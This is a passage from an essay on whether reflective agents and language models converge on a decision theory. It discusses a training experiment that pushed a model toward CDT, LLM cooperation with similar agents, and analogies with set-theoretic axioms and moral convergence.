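| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A defector always scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperator in the same group. But the group's average falls as defection spreads, and Kimi earned less at the end of training than at the start. Each answer is scored with the other 15 held fixed, much as a CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed. This training resembles the process that Bell and colleagues analysed, in which a learner gives up one-boxing. If the experimenters had rewarded each pair for its total score, the training would have favoured cooperation,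 because two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn nothing.

Kimi's reasoning changed along with its choices. At the start of training, it reasoned in the stall game that slashing the price does better whatever the other stall does. It then reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and held its price. By the last step, step 70, it still reasoned that the copy would think the same way, but concluded that both would therefore slash their prices.

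More surprisingly, training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after training as before. On DTBench, 24 attitude answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net loss of about a third of the answers that had matched EDT alone. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, so Kimi had learned more than how to play the training games.

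Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's understanding questions correctly, and any decline was too small to distinguish from noise. A model can therefore come to favour CDT more without becoming noticeably worse at understanding the alternatives, which weakens the inference from the correlation across models.

The new view also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its reasoning on the second question seems to have led it to agree with most LessWrong users that cooperation is rational. An agent that had settled on CDT by argument should give the same answer to both questions.

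Defecting against a copy doesn't always require CDT. Language models usually choose with some randomness, so two copies share a probability of cooperating but may still act differently. Suppose a model thinks that this probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it cooperates, it should then estimate the probability at 2/3, and if it defects, at 1/3. In the basic game, the expected values under EDT are:

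Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0.33

Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.67

This model should defect under EDT as well, because EDT favours cooperation in the basic game only if the model's own choice changes its estimate by more than 1/2. Kimi may have moved towards CDT partly because its training text links defection with CDT, not because only CDT's reasoning could win the games.

The experimenters present their result as showing that the effect is possible. They designed the games to produce it using few resources, and they don't know how strong it would be in the more varied games that companies might use. Later training could also reverse the effect.

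### Games against similar agents

Models could favour FDT in discussion and ignore it when they have to choose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, they behaved as follows:

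| Behaviour as the stated similarity rises | Models |
|---|---|
| Defects at 0%, and always cooperates once the score passes a point between 60% and 80% | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B |
| Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Always defects | GPT 5.4 mini |
| Mixes both acts at every score | GPT-4o |

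The models' written reasoning suggests that those that switched did so for roughly evidential reasons. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the justifications. By that classification, the justifications mostly cited maximising the model's own payoff and seldom mentioned the total for both players. As the stated similarity rose, they increasingly included the argument that a similar player would make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a CDT agent would, and defected even at 100% similarity.

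Other results suggest a cruder response to the idea of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. The kind of test that produced the score made little difference, although an EDT agent should care whether the test predicts behaviour in the game being played.

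In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. This suggests that they respond to correlation rather than favouring copies of themselves. But the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different families of models. If these models are converging on one account of rational choice, they don't yet interpret "rational" in the same way.

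The models made all these choices in games described in a prompt. The choices are better evidence of how a model acts than its opinion of EDT, but they don't show what it would do in the middle of a long task, where it isn't told that the other agent is similar to it.

### Reasoning, shared text or training incentives

If better reasoning explains the trend, more capable models reject CDT because they are better at identifying its flaws. The correlation holds across companies, remains after the check for misunderstanding, and appears within a single model when it reasons for longer. Someone who expects convergence would predict this pattern. But models also change their answers when a prompt mentions philosophers or LessWrong, which good reasoners should not do. The trend also shows at most partial convergence, on rejecting CDT, because the benchmark has too few questions that distinguish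 EDT, FDT and UDT.

Shared training text could explain the agreement instead. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and some developers may also train their models on other models' answers. In an informal test in 2025, every model took one box, and some used names and abbreviations that are more common on LessWrong than in philosophy departments. Agreement among seven models may therefore be weaker evidence of convergence than agreement among seven independent thinkers. But the training text also includes academic defences of two-boxing, so this explanation must account for why more capable models side with LessWrong. Perhaps they were trained on more text from LessWrong, or are better at predicting what their testers believe.

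The Kimi experiment shows that training incentives can change attitudes, but the incentive it used favours CDT, while the trend across models is away from CDT. Incentives could explain the trend if companies mostly reward groups of agents for their joint results. If companies instead use a lot of training like Kimi's and their models still reject CDT more with each release, something else must be outweighing that training. A contributor to DTBench suspects that companies have not yet done much training of this kind. If so, incentives may have had little effect so far in either direction.

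To separate the three explanations, researchers would need models that had never read about Newcomb's problem. They could remove all discussion of decision theory from the training text and train models of several sizes. Some copies of each would then play no games, some would play games with individual scores like Kimi's, and some would play for a joint score. The researchers would explain each theory to every model in neutral terms, then test them on unfamiliar cases. The explanations predict different results:

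| Main explanation | No games | Individual scores | Joint scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Abler models reject CDT more | Abler models reject CDT more, despite the training | Abler models reject CDT more |
| Shared text | No trend with ability | No trend with ability | No trend with ability |
| Training incentives | No consistent preference | Models favour CDT | Models reject CDT |

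The experiment would be expensive, and the filtering could never be perfect, because ordinary writing is full of arguments such as "what if everyone did that?" A cheaper test would be to take two copies of an existing model and train one towards CDT and the other towards EDT. Researchers would tell both copies how they had been trained, give them the best arguments on each side and let them think at length. If the copies still disagreed while understanding the theories equally well, their starting points would have mattered more than their reflection. If they agreed, they might only have returned to the view favoured in the text they were both originally trained on, so researchers would still want to repeat the test on models that had never read about the problem.

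## The analogy with mathematics

Mathematicians in different countries and centuries have proved the same theorems. They are a better example of agreement through reasoning than language models that learned from the same text, which can agree without having reasoned well. Reflective agents might come to agree about decision theory as mathematicians do about theorems. But mathematicians agree far more about what follows from their axioms (the statements they assume without proof) than about which axioms to adopt.

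When someone announces a mathematical proof, other experts check it and expect to reach a verdict, even if that takes years. An essay in Scientific American gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Mathematicians disagree about whether the proof is correct, but they don't conclude that the question has no answer. According to the essay, they agree much less about whether particular axioms are true.

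Like mathematicians, decision theorists nearly always agree about the result of applying a given formula to a fully described case. In Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theorists accept each other's calculations but disagree about which one should guide the choice. This is more like a disagreement about axioms. The agreement that proofs produce among mathematicians is therefore weak evidence that reflective agents would settle on one decision theory.

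### Definitions of computability

The best mathematical case for convergence comes from the 1930s, when several logicians tried to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules without ingenuity. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used systems of equations. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions define the same functions.

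Such proofs work by simulation. To show that Church's notation can express whatever a Turing machine computes, one encodes the tape, the machine's position and its internal state as an expression, then writes a function that turns the expression for each step into the next. Applying that function repeatedly reproduces the whole computation. A similar translation works in the other direction.

These logicians started with very different ideas, but they were all trying to define the same informal notion and agreed about clear examples of it, such as adding two numbers. Gödel still doubted that Church's definition was right until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating.

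*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues against a single correct decision theory by analogy with models of computation. Nobody asks which model is the true one, and the essay argues that there is likewise no reason to ask which decision theory is. But its examples include finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory and are weaker than Turing machines. A finite automaton cannot check whether a row of a's of any length is followed by equally many b's, because it would have to count without limit. A commenter replied that researchers prove which models are equivalent and which are more powerful, and expected some decision theories to turn out better than others for any agent able to use them.

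Another reader asked what it would mean for one decision theory to be "better" than another. One model of computation is at least as powerful as another if it can compute everything the other can. Decision theories have no obvious counterpart to this, since an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem isn't doing everything a two-boxer does and more.

CDT and EDT can't be equivalent in the way the definitions of computability are, because they recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem. Being able to simulate each other wouldn't make them equivalent. A Turing machine that simulates a calculation in Church's notation has done the calculation, but a CDT agent can simulate an EDT agent perfectly, work out that she would take one box, and still take both.

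Decision theorists have found more limited equivalences. In 1981, David Lewis compared his version of CDT with those of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, and Jordan Howard Sobel, and concluded that they expressed one idea in different ways. This is convergence of a sort, but these theorists already shared a goal, as the logicians of the 1930s did. They all wanted a theory on which an agent should take both boxes.

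### What representation theorems prove

Another possible link between CDT and EDT is that both have representation theorems. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximised an expected value. Suppose she would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads. She is treating rain as more than 50% likely, even if she has never put a number on it. The axioms ensure that all her preferences are consistent enough to be described this way.

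Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. In it, an agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Her ranking must be complete (for any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). She must also obey the sure-thing principle. For example, if two bets pay the same amount when it rains, her preference between them should depend only on what they pay when it doesn't.

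Savage's theory assumes that the states don't depend on the act, but his axioms don't settle whether this means causal or evidential independence. In Newcomb's problem, the two readings lead to different choices. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", with the same probabilities for both acts, taking both boxes is $1,000 better. But if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both acts, the expected values equal EDT's, and taking one box is far better.

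In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist will object to treating "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states, because the contents of the box are already fixed and the agent's choice therefore affects whether the predictor is right. An evidential theorist will object to treating "the box contains the money" and "the box is empty" as the states, because the choice is evidence about what the box contains. Both can accept Savage's axioms and still disagree about how to apply them.

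Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided the need for independent states. Their agent ranks propositions, including propositions about her own acts, by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. They replaced the sure-thing principle with an averaging axiom. If she would rather learn that her prize is a car than that it is a bicycle, learning that it is one or the other must rank in between. A further axiom lets us tell from her preferences when she regards two propositions as equally probable. An agent who satisfies these axioms ranks her acts by the EDT formula.

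James Joyce's 1999 theorem, which MacAskill and colleagues use to put CDT and EDT on a common scale, assumes that an agent's preferences on each supposition obey axioms like those of Jeffrey and Bolker. The theorem yields EDT if she supposes her acts evidentially and CDT if she supposes them causally.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Main axiom besides a complete, transitive ranking | Where CDT and EDT part |
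|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Acts | Sure-thing principle | Which states count as independent of the act |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions, including acts | Averaging | The theorem yields EDT |
| Joyce | Propositions, on various suppositions | Averaging within each supposition | How the agent supposes that she acts |

All three theorems also require the agent to rank more acts or propositions than any real agent has considered. Under Savage's axioms, her preferences determine a single assignment of probabilities, while under Jeffrey and Bolker's they are usually compatible with several. Joyce narrows these down by adding axioms about which propositions she is more confident in.

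Joyce's theorem is the closest thing to an equivalence result for CDT and EDT, but it shows only that they have the same structure, not that they recommend the same acts. An agent who followed either theory could satisfy the shared axioms, so no argument from them alone can favour one theory over the other. An agent who checked only that her preferences satisfied these axioms could settle on either theory. A UDT agent could pass a similar check by ranking policies instead of acts. Choosing between the theories requires a further principle, and mathematicians have had to make similar choices when their axioms left a question open.

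### How the axiom of choice won acceptance

The axiom of choice allows mathematicians to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. If the sets are infinitely many pairs of shoes, the rule can be to pick the left shoe from each pair. There is no such rule for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, but according to the axiom there is still a set with one sock from each pair.

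In 1904, Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice to prove that every set can be well-ordered, that is, arranged so that every non-empty part has a first member. The proof caused an uproar. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, draws on a history by Gregory Moore to explain how opinion changed. Zermelo argued that the axiom was self-evident and pointed out that mathematicians had long used it without stating it. Three of its harshest critics, the French analysts Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, had relied on it without noticing.

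Zermelo also listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without the axiom of choice, such as the theorem that countably many countable sets together form a countable set. (A set is countable if its members can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.) This second argument became stronger as the axiom found uses outside set theory. In 1930, B. L. van der Waerden published an influential algebra textbook that used it. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove it from the 1937 edition, but so many algebraists protested the loss that he restored it in 1950.

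Critics of the axiom of choice objected that it asserts that sets exist without saying how to construct them. That objection faded as mathematicians grew comfortable with the idea that a set can exist even if nobody can define it. Maddy argues that other standard axioms were also accepted partly because they were intuitive and partly because they had useful consequences, and that calling them self-evident hides this history.

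Decision theorists also defend some principles as obvious and others by their results, such as protection from money pumps. They may sometimes rely on a principle they officially reject, as the French analysts did. For example, a two-boxer at least comes close to this if he refuses to press Egan's button because pressing it would be bad news about himself.

Algebraists agreed about which theorems they wanted, so they could all see what was lost when van der Waerden left the axiom of choice out of his second edition. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can point to the million dollars, but two-boxers deny that the money counts in favour of taking one box. A decision theory could win acceptance as the axiom of choice did if it gave both sides something they wanted and couldn't get without it. People who design machines to cooperate with copies of those machines might agree on such a theory, though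 perhaps only as a procedure for the machines to follow.

### A question the axioms leave open

The continuum hypothesis, or CH, is a harder case. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the numbers on a continuous line) than whole numbers, although both sets are infinite. CH is the claim that no set has a size between these two. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute CH, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either.

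W. Hugh Woodin has searched for a new axiom that would settle the question. In *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V* (2010), he takes encouragement from an earlier success. Nikolai Luzin asked whether the projective sets, a certain family of sets of real numbers, are all measurable (roughly, have a well-defined length), and predicted that nobody would ever know. The standard axioms do not settle whether they are. But a theorem that Donald Martin and John Steel proved in 1985 implies that they are if enough extremely large infinite sets exist. Woodin regards this as a discovery of the correct axioms for that part of mathematics.

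Axioms about large infinities don't settle the continuum hypothesis (CH). Woodin therefore hopes to find an "ultimate" version of Gödel's constructible universe, which is a tightly organised universe of sets. The ultimate version would have room for every large infinity. *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) explains that CH follows from the axiom Woodin has proposed for this purpose. He had earlier argued that CH was false.

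Woodin's plan depends partly on unproved mathematics. His HOD Conjecture is, roughly, that if a certain very large infinity exists, the universe of sets must be close to the part of it that can be defined in a particular way. *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) notes that a weak form of his conjecture about the ultimate universe implies a weak form of the HOD Conjecture, so refuting the weak HOD Conjecture would refute the other as well. According to *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026), the HOD Conjecture is false if a further assumption about large infinities is consistent. Mathematicians who disagree about CH would accept a proof about the HOD Conjecture, and it could rule out one way of settling their disagreement.

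Joel David Hamkins thinks the search for an axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis (CH) cannot succeed. Cohen's technique of forcing extends one universe of sets to a larger one. From any universe, forcing can reach one where CH is true and another where it is false. *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (Hamkins 2012) therefore compares CH to a light switch. Hamkins holds that these universes are equally real, and that knowing how CH behaves across them answers the question. Because set theorists have worked in both kinds of universe, he predicts that they will stop finding any new axiom obvious once they learn that it settles CH.

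His main example is an argument by Chris Freiling. Suppose every point on a line has its own countable list of points, and someone throws two darts at the line. The second dart will almost certainly miss the first point's list, because a countable list takes up no length. The order of the throws shouldn't matter, so the first dart will almost certainly miss the second point's list too. Freiling concluded that, however the lists are chosen, there must be two points neither of which is on the other's list.

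If CH is true, that conclusion is false, because the points can then be put in an order where each has only countably many before it. If each point's list contains the points before it, then for any two points, one is on the other's list. Hamkins reports that many mathematicians like the argument about darts until they learn that it refutes CH.

Similarly, many people find the dominance principle in decision theory obvious, but one-boxers reject its causal version because it leads to two-boxing. If Hamkins's prediction also holds here, no principle that settles Newcomb's problem will stay obvious to both one-boxers and two-boxers. However, set theorists on both sides can explore universes where CH is true and universes where it is false, whereas a two-boxer who imagines one-boxing sees only an agent giving up $1,000.

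In a later paper, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) describes how CH could have become a standard axiom. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus using infinitesimals, quantities larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. He imagines that they had clearly described a second number system containing infinitesimals. Mathematicians would later have wanted to prove that this system was unique, as they did for the real numbers. There are several ways to construct it, and they are guaranteed to produce the same system only if CH is true. So mathematicians would have adopted CH as necessary for calculus, and when forcing later produced universes where CH is false, they would have thought those universes strange.

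Hamkins considers the objection that, even without CH, one of the constructions can be singled out as the smallest in a stronger sense. He replies that other candidates would have natural properties of their own. His thought experiment describes two communities of mathematicians that know the same theorems but have different axioms because they made the discoveries in a different order, though they might agree if they met. Reflective agents could likewise know every result about CDT and EDT and still differ because one group first thought about predictors and the other about lesions.

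### Pluralism when only one act is possible

If Hamkins is right, reflective mathematicians could stop arguing about whether CH is true without choosing an answer. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane asks whether people could likewise end arguments about what they ought to do. He starts from a puzzle about mathematics. If sets exist independently of people but have no effect on anything, it is hard to explain how people's beliefs about them could be reliable. A pluralist answers that there are many kinds of set-like things, enough for every consistent theory to be true of some of them.

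In flat geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to that line. In hyperbolic geometry there are many, and nobody needs to ask which is true of lines in general. Pluralists think similarly that the axiom of choice is true of sets and false of other things we could call "shmets". For them, the only remaining question is the practical one of which concept to use.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, exempts arithmetic from his pluralism because it determines which theories are consistent and whether a given program ever stops. His pluralism therefore leaves facts about what follows from what unchanged. He also suggests that debates about new axioms may really be practical ones.

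A pluralist about decision theory could say that an act is "C-rational" if CDT recommends it and "E-rational" if EDT does. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is C-rational and taking one is E-rational. Both camps can agree on this, and the pluralist adds that neither property is the real rationality. But an agent facing the boxes still has to decide how many to take because, as Clarke-Doane puts it, "we can only do one thing". He concludes that even complete knowledge of what one ought to do would leave open what to do.

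Matti Eklund disputes that conclusion in *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020). He imagines a property just like being what one ought to do, except that it never applies to helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. Such a property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to hesitate on Thursdays. An agent might therefore settle the matter by knowing what she ought to do, whatever similar properties there are. This is a good reply for properties that nobody cares about, but it helps less with C-rationality and E-rationality, because serious people already guide their choices by each of them. Clarke-Doane adds that his argument doesn't need rival properties, since even if there were only one such property, an agent could still ask whether to be guided by it.

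A pluralist mathematician can publish one result that assumes the continuum hypothesis and another that assumes its negation. A pluralist agent facing Newcomb's problem can similarly write down what each decision theory recommends, but she still has to take either one box or both. She could toss a coin, but she would need a reason to decide that way. She could also weight the two theories, as hedging agents do. But hedging agents use their credences that each theory is correct as weights, and a pluralist thinks that neither is uniquely correct. Her weights would have to measure how much she cares about each kind of rationality, and the facts don't determine how much she should care.

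An agent who accepts pluralism must still choose how to act, and two such agents can choose differently. In Newcomb's problem, one might take one box and the other both, even though they agree about every fact, including what each theory recommends. If all reflective agents became pluralists, they would converge in their beliefs about decision theory without converging on a decision procedure.

Pluralists about decision theory would still need to agree whenever they had to act together. Two engineers building one machine to face the predictor in Newcomb's problem can both be pluralists, but the machine will take either one box or two. If they disagree about how many it should take, they will have to bargain, and a proof about either theory won't settle the matter.

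## The analogy with ethics

Decision theory is closer to ethics than to mathematics in one respect, because ethics is also about what to do. Philosophers have long argued about whether ideal reflection would bring people to agree about ethics. Derek Parfit hoped that people might come to agree about secular ethics as they do about mathematics, but he wrote in 1984 that nobody could yet predict whether they would. He thought that religion had held back moral reasoning for most of history. Decision theorists have had even less time to reach agreement, since Newcomb's problem was first published in 1969.

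### Shared desires and shared accounts of reasons

Michael Smith made a strong claim of moral convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He called an agent fully rational if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options vividly and making her desires coherent. This definition doesn't specify what she ends up wanting. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would still have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and that if they didn't, nobody would have a reason to do anything. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he meant every possible agent, because agreement among actual people might only be due to their having started out with similar desires.

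Smith's convergence claim allows for differences in taste. A wine drinker has a reason to visit a good wine bar, and a beer drinker can agree that he would have the same reason if he preferred wine. But Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out, using a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that ideals work differently. Someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it if she comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she comes to want to be. Smith's agents would therefore have to share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

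Sobel contrasts this with a weaker kind of agreement, in which rational agents might agree about what each of them has reason to do and still want completely different things. He thinks the most likely way for them to reach it is to accept the same account of practical rationality. A decision theory is a large part of such an account, so convergence on a decision theory resembles this weaker agreement. Agents could achieve it even if Smith was wrong that their desires would converge.

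Smith was optimistic partly because moral argument has ended some disputes that once looked permanent. Sobel replied that many of the successful arguments contained errors, were aimed at people in no position to object, or persuaded only people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Similarly, academic decision theorists may agree with one another because they had the same teachers, and so may LessWrong users.

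In his later *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made the more modest claim that people would largely agree about morality if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts and were free of distorting influences. He believed that there are moral truths and that people can recognise them, and accepted that lasting disagreement in ideal conditions would threaten this view. According to *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018), he also feared that disagreement among equally reliable experts might threaten the belief that anything matters.

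To reduce that threat, Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories recommend the same principles:

- Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will.
- Rule consequentialists look for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit compared the three groups to climbers on different sides of one mountain. His argument assumes that everyone has strong reasons to want whatever outcome is best from an impartial point of view. Members of all three groups have complained that he misrepresented their theory.

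Baumann grants the argument but objects that the three theories would still explain wrongness differently. A consequentialist and a Kantian may both condemn a lie, the first because of what happens when people accept lying and the second because not everyone could will its acceptance. Similarly, the engineers build the same one-boxing machine for different reasons. But while Parfit's climbers agree about which acts are wrong, causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree about how many boxes to take. Parfit's fear therefore applies fully to anyone who thinks that there is a correct decision theory and that careful people can find it.

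### Caligula and two excellent philosophers

Sharon Street argues that some possible agents would keep appalling values even after reflecting perfectly. Her best-known example, which she takes from Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about pain, and when he vividly imagines his victims' suffering, he only becomes keener to cause it. Street concludes that he makes no mistake by his own standards, though hardly any real person is like him. Anyone who says he has overlooked a reason to be kind has to explain how he could have discovered it by reflecting on what he already cares about.

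Caligula is a serious problem for Smith's claim, but not for convergence on a decision theory. Suppose he and a saint each face Newcomb's problem. He would spend the million on torture and she would spend it on medicine, but both want the money, and their values give them no reason to disagree about how many boxes to take. Decision theories take an agent's ends as given, so even agents with opposite ends can follow the same one.

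Another example counts more heavily against both kinds of convergence. Smith now accepts that his original argument failed, and explains why using two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each seeks reflective equilibrium, considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To show that one of them had reasoned badly, Smith would have to say which premises were credible. He can't do that without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would end up with, which is what he was trying to prove. One-boxers and two-boxers face the same difficulty, because it depends on how people justify their premises, whatever those premises are about.

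Smith has since offered a new argument that starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite, for instance, is a better parasite if it gets nourishment from its host more effectively. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, so Smith thinks they too can be better or worse by a standard that comes with being an agent. He believes such facts ultimately give all possible reflective agents the same moral obligations. Even if he is right, it is hard to see how the argument could settle Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers think the better agent is the one who tends to leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers think it is the one who takes all the money in the room.

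### Which idealised self to trust

Both hopes for convergence also require some description of ideal conditions, and different descriptions may lead the same person to different conclusions. Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised the popular idea that a person should want whatever she would want with full information. One difficulty is that she cannot fully appreciate every possible life at once, because part of the experience of living in a secluded community, for example, is not knowing what life is like elsewhere. Another is that a fully informed version of her might be so unlike her that she would have little reason to care what it wanted.

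The order in which an agent learns things may matter too. Suppose an altruist discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn her into an egoist. Should her idealised self read it? She now thinks the book would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had corrected her values. She could reflect in whichever way she now prefers, but she may be torn, and her present preference could be mistaken. If she instead asks which way of reflecting her idealised self would choose, she must already have decided which idealised self to ask.

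Carlsmith worries that if the endpoint of moral reflection is what makes a moral view correct, too little constrains reflection. If reflection led someone to want as many bricks as possible, making bricks would be the right thing for her to do. The problem may be less severe in practice, since very few plausible versions of anyone would devote their lives to bricks. Decision theory has similarly easy cases. Any way of idealising the student who thought studying was pointless will probably produce someone who studies.

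Idealisation raises a further problem in decision theory that ethics mostly avoids, because in ethics people can at least try to agree on how to deliberate before they debate what to want. Smith's fully rational agent deliberates correctly, which includes reasoning well about means and ends, and CDT and EDT are rival accounts of how to do that. If the description of ideal deliberation includes one of them, it assumes the answer that reflection was supposed to provide. If it lets each agent use the theory she started with, her conclusions may depend on that theory, as they do for agents that rewrite their own programs.

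People who don't believe in moral truths may also see no need for a moral theory. Carlsmith gives three claims that many people accept:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

The claims are inconsistent, so a realist concludes that at least one is false. Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should care about the inconsistency. He wants to defend systematic ethics, but he doesn't think a taste for consistency or a fear of money pumps is enough to justify it.

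An agent could be indifferent to decision theory in the same way. MacAskill attributed his own mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing to hedging between the theories, but someone else might have the same habits and decline to explain them. Agents will converge on a theory only if they want one. An agent designing a successor has a practical reason to want one, because it has to specify how the successor will handle cases neither has met.

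### Forecasts of moral agreement

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is one of the most detailed recent attempts to predict where moral reflection will lead. They think it unlikely that, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would find the correct moral view and be strongly motivated to act on it. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to converge.

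MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the second possibility with two people who both become classical utilitarians and want as much pleasure as possible. The two could still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these questions "free parameters". They also compare reflection to walking in a partly random direction. Two people who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do today partly because they have reflected so little.

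AI could correct many factual errors and let each person simulate billions of long periods of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would remove some disagreements. But people might start from different values and use AI advisers with different training. They might also choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do.

The essay doesn't give a probability of moral convergence. It reports that MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value, up from less than 1% in an earlier book. That figure is an average over many possible futures, not the chance that people will agree, and it allows for people with different moral views to trade with one another and each get much of what they want.

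Some of these arguments apply to decision theory too. In both subjects, present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would still agree if technology were much more advanced. People with very different values agree today that health and wealth are good, because both are useful for almost any goal. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more directly. Decision theories likewise agree on most everyday choices, but their followers would disagree more often if it became common to copy agents and predict their choices accurately.

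The argument from free parameters is weaker for decision theory, which has only a few main candidates rather than a vast space of them. UDT has more open questions, such as which prior to use and how much to compute before choosing a policy, and its followers might never agree on all of them. But small differences matter less than they do in ethics. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best experience might each see little value in a galaxy designed by the other, while two UDT agents with slightly different priors would make the same choice in most problems.

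### When values look like a decision theory

Caligula and the saint can share a decision theory because they disagree only about what to do with the money. Values and decision theory are harder to separate when agents care about their copies, their commitments or things that might have happened.

Suppose a CDT agent plays the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and values each dollar her twin wins at a fraction a of a dollar for herself. Her totals are:

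| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 + a × $1,000,000 | a × $1,001,000 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 + a × $1,000 |

In both columns, cooperating is better whenever a is greater than 0.001. So she cooperates even if she values her twin's dollar only as much as a fifth of a cent of her own. An EDT agent who cares only about her own money also cooperates. Someone who watched this game might wrongly conclude that the two agents share a decision theory, or that the first has given up CDT. They would choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which offers the same amounts of money but has no twin to care about. There, the CDT agent takes both boxes and the EDT agent takes one.

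Valuing commitments can have a similar effect. Suppose a CDT agent would rather lose $5,000 than break a promise. If she has promised a driver $1,000 for a lift out of the desert, she pays when she reaches the city, just as a UDT agent would. At a fare of $10,000 she would keep the money, but the UDT agent would still pay a driver who was 99% accurate at predicting who would pay. If the driver were only guessing, the promise-keeper would still pay $1,000, but the UDT agent would not, because being the kind of agent who pays would not make a lift more likely.

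An agent might even acquire such a value on purpose. In the toxin puzzle, someone wins a prize if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She gets the prize for the intention alone, so by tomorrow she will have no reason to drink. If she foresees this, she may be unable to form the intention. The rules forbid outside incentives such as bets, but the philosopher Richard Chappell describes the hope that a promise to herself would give her an internal one. A CDT agent who could create such incentives at will could often change her values instead of her theory. For example, before someone copied her program, she could add a strong concern for any copy of herself, which would make both copies cooperate without changing how either one reasons.

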